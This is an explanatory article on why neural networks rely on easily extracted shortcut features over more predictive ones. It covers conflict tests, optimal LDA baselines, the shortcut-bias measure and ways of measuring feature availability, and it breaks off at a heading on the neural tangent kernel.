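# Feature availability versus predictivity: which features neural networks use

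## Two reasons a network may use a feature

A neural network's input usually has several features that could help it find the right answer, but the trained network often relies on only some of them. Which ones it uses depends partly on predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and partly on availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input and use it. A network can rely on an easily extracted feature even when another feature predicts better. It may then score well on ordinary tests but fail wherever the easier feature points to the wrong answer.

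A standard example is Waterbirds, an image collection introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made the images by pasting birds from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of forest. A classifier (a system that sorts inputs into classes) can therefore get most answers right from either the bird or the background.

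Each image's label is its correct answer. A feature is any property computable from the input, so the kind of bird and the kind of background are both features, and both predict the label. The bird is the core feature because it defines the label. The background is a shortcut feature because it only tends to match the label, and a classifier that relies on it will misclassify a pelican in a bamboo forest.

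### Why accuracy does not show which feature is at work

Training accuracy can't distinguish a network that recognizes birds from one that relies on backgrounds and has memorized the exceptions. The background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training images correctly, and a large network can memorize the rest. Only about 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern, and 56 of those show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the rare combinations, but either kind of network could do this.

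Testing a classifier on new images from the same source doesn't show which feature it uses. A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background can both score 95% on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on more pictures of the same kind can't show which one it used. When the experimenters removed the link between location and class, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had been using location.

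D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Underspecification is common, and they found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. Two runs that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, could learn different shortcuts and still get the same test score.

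A conflict test avoids this problem. The experimenter shows the classifier inputs whose features point to different labels and sees which feature the answer follows. For a waterbird on land, the answer "waterbird" follows the bird and "landbird" follows the background. The two hypothetical classifiers above both score 95% on ordinary images, but on these conflicting images they score 95% and 0%. The Waterbirds test set contains many such images because it splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues' network had 97.3% average accuracy on the training mix but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

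Conflict tests are one kind of deliberate distribution shift, a change between the data a network was trained on and the data it is given later. Shifts can also be unplanned, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A shortcut does little visible harm until a shift occurs.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a conflict test shows which cue a network follows when cues disagree, not how much its ordinary recognition depends on each cue. For example, a classifier that follows the background in every conflict may still recognize birds well against a plain white wall.

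The way a test is scored also affects how strong a network's preference appears. The best-known conflict test for images combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains that the test's score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture, which leaves out answers that match neither. A network that names the shape in 30% of images, the texture in 20% and something else in 50% therefore has a "shape bias" of 60%. The test images can also skew the result. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture covers much more of each image than the shape does, so part of the apparent preference may come from how the experimenters made the images.

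Other tests randomize one feature instead of putting the cues in conflict. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) replaces one feature's value in each test example with a value drawn at random from the data, which removes the feature's relationship to the label and leaves everything else unchanged. If accuracy on a two-class task drops to 50%, the network was relying on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network was ignoring it.

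### What training does, and what a probe can read

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The weights typically start at random values. Training compares the network's answers with the labels, computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This process, repeated many thousands of times, is called gradient descent. The loss depends only on how well the answers match the labels, so any feature that reduces it can become part of the network's decision rule, whether the feature belongs to the bird or the background.

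Not every model can use every feature. A linear model compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and answers "yes" if the sum is higher. Suppose the input is two bits and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1, a rule known as XOR. Two 0s must give "no", so the threshold cannot be below zero. A single 1 must give "yes", so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of both weights exceeds it too, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to two 1s. A nonlinear network with a hidden layer can compute XOR, but it has to build the feature up in steps, which gives a first idea of what makes a feature hard to extract. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a feature of this type as the difficult one and a feature that a single linear layer can read as the easy one.

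Most networks in practical use are first pretrained on a large general collection of images or text, then fine-tuned, which means trained for a shorter time on the task at hand. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on Waterbirds. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the language task, the shortcut feature is the presence of the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", which appear unusually often in contradictory pairs. Pretraining matters for availability because it may make some features easy to read off before fine-tuning begins.

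To find out what a network has picked up, researchers often train a probe, also called a decoder. They freeze the network, feed it inputs, record the activity of one layer, and train a small classifier to recover some feature from that activity. Hermann and Lampinen used a single linear layer for each probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network's answer depends on it. As Jiang and colleagues note, an image network whose answers follow texture may still encode shape in its inner layers.

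### Two explanations that natural data mix together

Suppose a conflict test shows that a network follows the background. Why would it?

A network may use an image's background because the background predicts the label well. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information absent from the picture, so even the best possible classifier would use the ink on data like the training data. Relying on the ink is a problem because the training data differ from the clinic, where nobody has marked the lesion yet, and not because the network prefers ink to other features.

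Another possible reason a network uses the background is that it is easy to extract. In the stars-and-moons task, the network used location rather than shape even though both predicted the label perfectly, so predictivity doesn't explain the preference. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut because its design keeps it from relying on location. Ease of extraction therefore depends on the network as well as the feature.

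The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists both reasons. Networks tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut, which can make the shortcut more predictive in the training data.

In natural data, the two reasons are nearly always mixed. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears. Color is simple to read and is right except for polar bears, while shape takes a more complex rule but is almost always right. Because the features differ in both predictivity and simplicity, a network's choice between them is little evidence of how it would trade one against the other. With photographs, it is often impossible even to determine how much the features differ. Hermann and Lampinen stress that in ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled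 photographs, nobody knows or controls how strongly each visual feature is associated with each label. Waterbirds is better in this respect because its makers set the background's predictivity. But although the species defines the label perfectly, a small or blurred bird may leave the species in doubt, so how well the visible bird predicts the label is an open question.

To separate availability from predictivity, researchers can build datasets in which each varies independently. If two features are equally predictive and networks consistently favor one, predictivity cannot explain the preference. Researchers can then gradually make the favored feature less predictive. The point at which networks stop favoring it measures how large a disadvantage in predictivity its availability can offset.

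### How the two factors came apart

People worried about learners that succeed for the wrong reason long before neural networks existed. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, was actually reading the faces of the people asking them, and machine learning researchers borrowed his name for classifiers that rely on unintended cues. "Dataset bias" is another older term for this problem.

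Geirhos and colleagues gathered these scattered cases under the name "shortcut learning" in 2020. They defined a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They explained only in outline what makes a solution easy to learn, saying that it depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss, the optimization method, and poorly understood interactions among these.

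Two studies from the same year examined this question with artificial data. Hermann and Lampinen set easy features against difficult ones while controlling how often each matched the label. Shah and colleagues ranked features by how complicated a boundary a classifier needs to use them. Both found cases in which networks relied on a simpler feature instead of a more predictive one, which predictivity alone could not explain. The two teams measured simplicity in different ways, and neither had a general term for the property that competed with predictivity.

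In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "availability" for how easily a feature can be extracted. They observed that research on feature use had mostly looked at predictivity, and that an earlier theoretical notion of a feature's "strength" had combined predictivity with ease of extraction. They built datasets in which they could set the two independently, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They made this comparison because when both features carry information, some use of the less predictive one is correct, and only the excess needs explaining.

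Other researchers have adopted these terms. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses both to compare two types of network, and notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity because researchers do not agree on what counts as simple.

### "Shortcut" and "spurious"

Researchers also call shortcut features "spurious". Hermann and colleagues treat the two words as largely synonymous, but note that "spurious" often suggests an accident in how the dataset was assembled, while "shortcut" suggests a feature that a model picks up easily. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes them more sharply, treating a spurious correlation as a property of the data that becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it.

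In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found that very few relied on that definition. Most called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalize to new data, differed from what a person would use, or could do harm. A feature can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and that any definition has to compare features with each other.

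Here, the core feature is the one that defines the label or, if no feature fully defines it, the one that predicts it best. A shortcut feature is easier to extract than the core feature and correlates with the label in training, but may not elsewhere. It is still a shortcut feature even if a particular network doesn't rely on it. Which feature is core and which is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat in the photograph, the background would be the core feature, and a classifier that relied on the bird might fail outside the training data.

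## Predictivity and how much weight each feature deserves

The background in Waterbirds carries some information about the label, so a network that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Availability is needed to explain only the use beyond what predictivity justifies. To calculate how much use is justified, Hermann and colleagues made their artificial data simple enough that the best classifier has an exact formula.

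### Two noisy features

Each example in their data has a label y, which is equally often +1 and −1, and two numbers, a shortcut feature s and a core feature c:

s = m·y + noise

c = M·y + noise

The shortcut feature s averages m in the positive class and −m in the negative class, and the core feature c averages M and −M. Each feature has Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the two noise terms have correlation r. If r is positive, an example whose s is above its class average tends to have a c above its class average too.

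Anyone who had to classify with one feature alone would do best to go by its sign. A feature's predictivity p is the probability that its sign matches the label. For the shortcut feature this is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m, so a larger m means a more predictive feature. The same relation gives the mean that produces a chosen predictivity:

m = √2 · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which is used to compute areas under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04. A predictivity of 0.5 is chance and corresponds to a mean of zero.

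### Why the weaker feature deserves some weight

Suppose the core feature has predictivity 0.9, the shortcut feature has 0.85, and their noise is independent (r = 0). The best classifier computes m·s + M·c and uses the sign of the total as its answer. It is right about 95% of the time. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 90% of the time, so it would make about twice as many errors.

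A positive correlation usually shrinks this benefit, because the two features then tend to be wrong on the same examples. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, a study of how people combine evidence, similarly finds that an ideal observer should give positively correlated evidence less weight because it is partly redundant. Hermann and colleagues write that some reliance on the shortcut feature is optimal when the features are correlated within a class. That is true for the values just given, but the reason is that the weaker feature carries information of its own. A positive correlation only lowers its weight relative to the core feature's.

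The best classifier for correlated features comes from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that finds the weighted sum that best separates two classes. When both classes are Gaussian with the same variances and correlation, as here, no classifier makes fewer errors. Up to a common factor, which doesn't affect any decision, its weights are:

weight on s = m − r·M

weight on c = M − r·m

Hermann and colleagues set r to 0.6 in their main experiments. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the weight on the shortcut feature is then 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28, or about 0.27, and the weight on the core feature is 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04, or about 0.66. The best classifier therefore gives the shortcut feature about two fifths of the core feature's weight, which raises accuracy only slightly, from 90% to 90.7%.

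### When the weaker feature should count in reverse

Under this formula, the shortcut feature's weight is zero when m equals r·M, which here means a mean of 0.77 and a predictivity of about 0.78. Below that, the weight is negative, so a high s moves the best classifier toward the negative class, even though a high s alone still points to the positive class.

With r = 0.6 and a core predictivity of 0.9, the formulas give:

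| Predictivity of s | Weight on s | Weight on c | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 92.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 90.7% |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0.82 | 90.0% |
| 0.60 | −0.52 | 1.13 | 92.4% |
| 0.50 | −0.77 | 1.28 | 94.5% |

The oddest result is in the last row, where a shortcut feature unrelated to the label helps more than one that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

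In the extreme case, a feature that can't predict anything by itself can still improve a prediction. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features. The first equals the label plus some disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly the label. Statisticians call a feature like the second one a suppressor variable.

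A shortcut feature with a predictivity of 0.6 predicts the same label as the core feature, but less reliably. Its class means are only 0.25 and −0.25, so a reading of s = 2 is nearly all noise. Since the two features share noise, the core reading is probably about 1.2 too high as well. A core reading of 0.5 would favor the positive class on its own, but it is lower than expected for a positive example with this much shared noise, so the best classifier predicts the negative class.

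This effect has long been known in other fields. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, describes the same threshold for averaging two measurements of one quantity in physics. The less precise measurement gets zero weight when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller uncertainty to the larger, and negative weight when the correlation is higher. *Regression with strongly correlated data* explains the intuition behind negative weights. If both measurements err upward, the true value lies below both, so a weighted average can reach it only if one weight is negative. In regression, this effect is called "negative suppression". In an example from *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, two variables correlate at 0.44 and 0.10 with an outcome and at 0.60 with each other, and their regression weights are 0.59 and −0.26.

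The threshold depends heavily on r. Hermann and colleagues repeated their main experiment with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8, for which the weight reaches zero at predictivities of about 0.70 and 0.85, respectively. So a classifier should give a shortcut feature that is right 85% of the time a fair amount of weight when r is 0.4 and practically none when r is 0.8.

### Why the best classifier can serve as a baseline

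If every value of s is multiplied by 64 and nothing else changes, the best classifier divides its weight on s by 64. The product of weight and feature stays the same, and so does every decision. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) proves this for LDA under any rescaling of the inputs. *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis by Projection* (2021) notes that the invariance extends to every invertible affine transformation, meaning any combination of stretching, rotating and shifting that can be undone.

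Not every classifier behaves this way. *LCDB 1.1* found that support vector machines, another family of classifiers, performed noticeably better after rescaling.

This makes LDA a useful baseline. Amplification, one of Hermann and colleagues' two ways of making a feature more available, changes the feature's scale in the input but not its predictivity or the optimal decisions. If a network's decisions shift as the scale changes, predictivity can't be the cause. Their other method, nesting, passes a feature through nonlinear layers that LDA can't undo, so for those experiments they fitted LDA to the original values of s and c.

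### Reliance and shortcut bias

To measure which feature a classifier follows, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 probe points. The grid crosses 30 evenly spaced values of s, from −3m to 3m, with 30 values of c, from −3M to 3M. At each point they record the classifier's decision d and compute:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ d·sign(s)| − |Σ d·sign(c)| )

Here n is the number of probe points, Σ sums over all of them, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. Hermann and colleagues say the score ranges from −1 to +1. That range requires d to be 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one, although the labels are +1 and −1.

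A classifier that uses only the shortcut feature outputs 1 at the 450 points where s is positive, so the first sum is 450. The second sum is zero because c is positive at half of these points and negative at the other half. Reliance is therefore (2/900) × 450, or +1. By the same arithmetic, a classifier that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1.

A classifier that uses both features equally has its boundary along the diagonal of the grid. It outputs 1 at the 225 points where both features are positive. Where the features have opposite signs, its output matches s at half the points and c at the other half, so these points cancel out in each sum. Both sums are 225, and reliance is zero.

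For any classifier that gives the agreed answer whenever the two features agree, the formula for reliance reduces to 2f − 1, where f is the share of conflicting points on which the classifier follows the shortcut feature. Reliance then ranges from −1, if the classifier never follows the shortcut on those points, to +1, if it always does.

The optimal classifier from the worked example, with weights of 0.27 and 0.66, follows the shortcut feature at about 16% of the conflicting points. Its reliance is therefore about −0.7. Shortcut bias is the difference between a network and this standard:

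shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A network that uses both features equally has a reliance of zero but a shortcut bias of about 0.7, because equal use gives the shortcut feature too much weight. If both features had predictivity 0.9, equal use would be optimal and the same network would have no bias. A network that ignored the shortcut feature entirely would have a bias of about −0.3, because it uses the feature too little. A network that used only the shortcut feature would have a bias of about 1.7. Hermann and colleagues give −1 to +1 as the range for both reliance and bias, but bias is the difference between two reliance scores, so it can be as large as 2.

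### What the measure leaves out

The probe points don't resemble the training data. In the worked example, the two features have opposite signs in about 15% of training cases but at half of the probe points, many of which lie in corners where real examples almost never fall. These conflicts help reveal which feature the network prefers. But the bias score isn't an error rate, and a network with a large bias may lose little accuracy on ordinary data.

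The grid also changes shape with predictivity, because its width depends on the class means. A fixed classifier that adds s and c has a reliance of zero when both predictivities are 0.9. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.6, the grid covers a much narrower range of s, and the same classifier has a reliance of about −0.8. The baseline uses the same grid, which corrects for some of this, but comparing bias across predictivities still needs more care than comparing it across scales.

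The formula takes absolute values, so it can't distinguish a classifier that counts the shortcut feature in favor of a class from one that counts it against. At a predictivity of 0.6, the optimal weight on s is negative. A network with an equally large positive weight would have the same reliance and a shortcut bias of zero, despite using the feature in the wrong direction. This matters in practice because Hermann and colleagues varied the shortcut's predictivity between 0.5 and 0.9, and with r = 0.6, much of that range is below the threshold of 0.78. A reliance of zero is also ambiguous, because a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere scores zero too.

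The "optimal" classifier is an estimate, because Hermann and colleagues fitted LDA to a sample. The error is small with 3,200 training examples and two features; each estimated class mean is typically off by about 0.02. Smaller samples or more features would make this baseline less reliable, especially where a weight is negative. Lista warns that the correlation must be known accurately in that case, and *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that mixing positive and negative weights can cancel shared errors but may be unstable.

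The baseline's largest limitation is that it requires knowing how the data were generated. Here the data have two classes and two features, both Gaussian with equal variances. If the classes have other distributions, LDA still gives an answer, but it may no longer be the best one. For most photographs or sentences, nobody can list all the features, let alone their correlations.

### What predictivity doesn't tell

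A feature's predictivity is specific to a dataset, and a feature that predicts well in one may fail in another. Color is such a feature in Colored MNIST, an image set introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. As *Fishr* (2021) describes the setup, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. Color matches the label for 90% of the images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other half, but only 10% in the test data.

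Color is thus the more predictive feature in training, at 85% on average, but the less stable one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the color, and points out that a classifier trained in the ordinary way gets a lower training loss by using color. The optimal classifier for the training data also follows color whenever the two disagree. A network that does so therefore has no bias by the standard above, but it still fails badly on the test. The change in the data explains this failure without any need to invoke availability.

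A feature's predictivity also doesn't show why the feature correlates with the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds variants of Colored MNIST in which color and label are correlated for different reasons. In one, the experimenters keep some combinations of digit and color more often than others. In another, a hidden factor influences both color and label, and in a third, the label influences the color. All three can produce a similar correlation.

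It is also unsafe to infer a feature's role in the world from a model's use of it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a brain region that is important to a model's prediction of a disease. Readers will tend to assume that the region is correlated with the disease or even causes it, but it may only help the model cancel noise.

Prevalence, or how often a feature occurs, also differs from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies shortcuts that arise because an attribute dominates most of the training samples. But a common feature may not help predict the class. If 90% of the photographs in both classes show grass, for example, the presence of grass doesn't help distinguish them. A rare feature can be reliable where it occurs and still have low predictivity overall. Suppose half of all sentence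 pairs are contradictions, and the word "never" appears in a tenth of those and nowhere else. Every pair containing the word is a contradiction, yet a classifier that used only this word would be right just 55% of the time.

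## What makes a feature available, and how availability is measured

Availability, unlike predictivity, has no exact formula, and some ways of defining it explain nothing. Hermann and colleagues introduce it as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than "a purely statistical account would predict". If that were the whole definition, the claim that networks favor available features would be true whatever networks did. A researcher who found a network relying too much on backgrounds would call the background available, and one who found it relying too much on birds would say the same of the birds.

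In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images and found that the networks were more sensitive to the background than its predictivity justified. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. This conclusion doesn't explain the excess sensitivity, because they inferred availability from it.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers can fix a measure of availability and compute it for both features before they train the network and run a conflict test. This makes the claim that networks favor the more available feature falsifiable. Hermann and colleagues take this approach in most of their experiments. They change a property of the input that they hypothesize affects availability, then check whether the network's reliance on the feature changes with it.

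A useful measure should also be independent of predictivity. If it rises whenever a feature predicts the label better, it can't separate the two.

### Amplification and nesting

In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, the network never receives the shortcut feature s and the core feature c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers, x, into which the experimenters write both features:

e_s = α_s · w_s · s

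e_c = α_c · w_c · c

x = e_s + e_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1 in the 100-dimensional input space, so each feature has its own fixed pattern across the inputs. The factors α_s and α_c amplify the features. Only the ratio α_s/α_c matters, and in the main experiments it is at least 1, so the shortcut feature is never amplified less than the other.

Enlarging a feature and repeating it both amplify it. Writing s into four inputs gives the vector (s, s, s, s), which is twice as long as (s, 0, 0, 0). Four copies therefore amplify the feature by a factor of 2, and amplifying it by a factor of 64 would take 4,096 copies.

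Scale matters because gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If an input doubles, its weight moves twice as far in the first step, and the same change in the weight changes the output twice as much. The feature's contribution to the output therefore starts growing four times as fast, even though doubling the input doesn't change the best classifier's decisions.

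Nesting makes a feature harder to extract in a different way. The experimenters pass its vector through a random network before adding it to the input:

e′ = f_η(e)

η is the number of layers in this network. Each layer mixes all 100 numbers and then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Hermann and colleagues used random rotations for the mixing. Rotations and tanh don't destroy information, so the feature can in principle be recovered, but a network has to undo more layers as η grows. In these experiments, both features had an amplification of 0.1, and only the core feature went through extra layers.

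Both quantities pass the two tests, because the experimenters choose them before training and can change them without changing either feature's predictivity. But they are settings of a procedure for generating data, and photographs have no such settings.

### Area in an image

The closest equivalent in a photograph is the area a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues turned s and c into 224-by-224-pixel pictures, each showing a circle whose color depended on s and a square whose color depended on c, at random positions without overlap. The circle covered between 400 and 2,000 pixels, up to five times as many as the square.

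They treated the ratio of the areas as the ratio of the amplifications. But by the arithmetic above, spreading a value over four times as many pixels only doubles the length of its vector, so a ratio of 4 in the picture experiments is closer to a ratio of 2 in the experiments with lists of numbers.

Area is also easy to change in Waterbirds, where outlines of the birds are available. Hermann and colleagues enlarged or shrank the birds. They also divided images into a grid of nine cells with the bird in the middle and removed up to eight cells of background. In other versions, they turned the background gray, blurred it or covered it with noise. They used each change to test a guess about what makes a background easy to extract.

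Some of these changes probably affect predictivity too. An image with all eight background cells removed has almost no background left, and under heavy noise a forest may be hard to tell from a lake. The dataset still lists just as many waterbirds on water, but the visible background predicts the label less well. If a network then relies less on the background, reduced availability may be only part of the reason.

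### The smallest network that computes the feature

A large feature can still be hard to extract if computing it takes several steps. Hermann and Lampinen define a feature's difficulty by the simplest network that can extract it. Each of their inputs was a 32-bit string, with the easy, linear feature in the first 16 bits and the difficult XOR feature in the last 16.

The simplest possible easy feature is one input bit, which a network can read with one weight and a threshold. For the XOR of two bits, a and b, a hidden layer of two units is enough:

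h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

Two 0s give 0, a single 1 gives 1, and two 1s give 2 − 2 = 0.

This measure requires no training and doesn't depend on labels, but a small network can be hard to find. Paren uses parity, which extends XOR to more bits. Each feature has d bits, and its value depends on whether a particular half of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each extra bit in that half requires only about one more hidden unit. But the learner isn't told which half counts, and the number of possible halves rises from 70 for 8 bits to 12,870 for 16. Paren therefore measures availability by d, with longer features being less available.

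Paren lists several other definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary (Shah and colleagues' measure), the number of parameters a model needs, and the length of the shortest program that computes the feature. Paren argues that all of them reflect how much information it takes to describe the feature, so they should mostly agree except in specially constructed cases. That is plausible for measures of complexity, but these three don't account for scale. For example, multiplying a feature by 64 adds no pieces to the boundary and no parameters to the model.

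### Reading features from an untrained network

A practical way to measure a feature's availability is to take the network you intend to train, with its random starting weights, and test how accurately a linear probe can read the feature from its activations. Looking for the smallest network that can recognize the feature is less practical, because nobody knows what that network is for a texture or a bird.

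Hermann and Lampinen measured how easily features could be decoded from untrained networks, using pictures that each combined one of several shapes, textures and colors. In two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50, color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Probes on the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet identified color with 100% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing, so random filters evidently preserve a good deal of information about an image.

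These probes learned the feature's own values, and the three features were uncorrelated in the images, so the results couldn't depend on how well any feature predicted a label. If the features had been correlated, with most triangles red, for example, a probe for shape could have done well by using color.

The result depends on the network and the layer. Hermann and Lampinen also used pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. Probes identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% accuracy from ResNet-50. Chance accuracy was 4.3%. Accuracy also fell in AlexNet's later layers, so researchers have to choose a layer before comparing features.

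It's also unclear how much a network's starting state matters by the end of training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting weights in an image classifier. When they trained it with plain gradient descent on batches of 128 images and a low learning rate, it fit the training data almost perfectly whatever the size of those weights, but test accuracy was 85.0% with the smallest and 58.6% with the largest. The gap was only 4.3 points with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, and it disappeared with a well-tuned standard training recipe.

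Das and colleagues changed the size of the weights, not which features a probe could read, so their results are only indirect evidence about availability. An early advantage for color might survive because it comes from the architecture, which training does not change. Still, a measurement taken before training could be more informative under some training procedures than others.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

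Two probes can both reach perfect accuracy on their features even if one needed ten examples and the other ten thousand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for this difference in effort.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for 1,000 inputs, but only Alice knows the value of some feature for each input. She wants to send Bob all 1,000 values in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct value, sending that value takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and almost zero when p is close to 1.

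At first they have no trained probe, so they train one as they go. Alice sends a first block of values at full cost. She and Bob each train an identical probe on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block more cheaply. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the values. The total is the online code length:

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

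Here t₁ is the number of values in the first block, K is the number of values the feature can take, and p_i(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct values in the next block. The sum covers every block after the first. A shorter code means the feature is easier to extract.

For example, suppose two features each have two possible values. For both features, each of the first 100 labels takes one bit to encode. After that, the probe for the easy feature needs 0.1 bit per label. The probe for the hard feature learns nothing useful until label 500, and then it also needs 0.1 bit per label.

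| Labels | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–500 | 40 bits | 400 bits |
| 501–1,000 | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Total | 190 bits | 550 bits |

A probe that needs 0.1 bit to send a label assigns a probability of about 93% to the correct value. Both probes reach this level and end up equally accurate, but the hard feature's code is almost three times as long. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits.

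Voita and Titov also show how to separate the bits needed to learn the probe from those needed to correct its remaining errors. The finished probe could encode all 1,000 labels in 100 bits. The other 90 bits for the easy feature, and 450 for the hard one, were needed to learn the probe.

They offer a second version, the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(q ‖ prior) + expected cost of the labels

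The prior is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and q describes the weights after training, including how precisely each one must be set. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe q relative to the prior, and it is small when a simple probe is enough. The online code reflects how much data a probe needs and the variational code how complex it has to be, but the two gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments.

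Their tests show that accuracy alone can mislead. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorize. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). But the random tags took about 302,000 bits to send, while the real ones took only 173,000. This code length was also more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size.

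To predict shortcuts, researchers have to probe the network before training it on the task. They should also train the probe on examples in which the competing features are uncorrelated, for the same reason as with linear decodability.

### Counting the bits a whole network needs

A probe shows how easily a feature can be read from activations that already exist. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure how much it costs a fresh network to learn to use the feature. They shuffle every other feature at random across the training examples, so that only one can help predict the label. They then train networks on increasing amounts of this data and add up the excess loss:

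cost of a feature = Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ) − log₂ p_i(yᵢ)]

p_i(yᵢ) is the probability that a network trained on the examples before example i assigns to its correct label, and p_N(yᵢ) is the probability that the final network assigns to that label. If the networks learned at the same rates as the probes in the example above, the totals would again be 90 and 450 bits. Retraining after every example would be far too slow, so Marty and colleagues retrain only at certain dataset sizes.

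Subtracting the final network's loss removes the part of the loss caused by errors that remain after the network has learned the feature. But the result may still depend partly on predictivity, because a rule is harder to discover when some labels contradict it. Paren trained networks on a single parity feature and flipped some of the labels. The networks learned the parity less well as more labels were flipped, even when all the test labels were correct. A probe avoids this problem because it learns from the feature's own values rather than the task's labels.

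### Alignment with the neural tangent kernel

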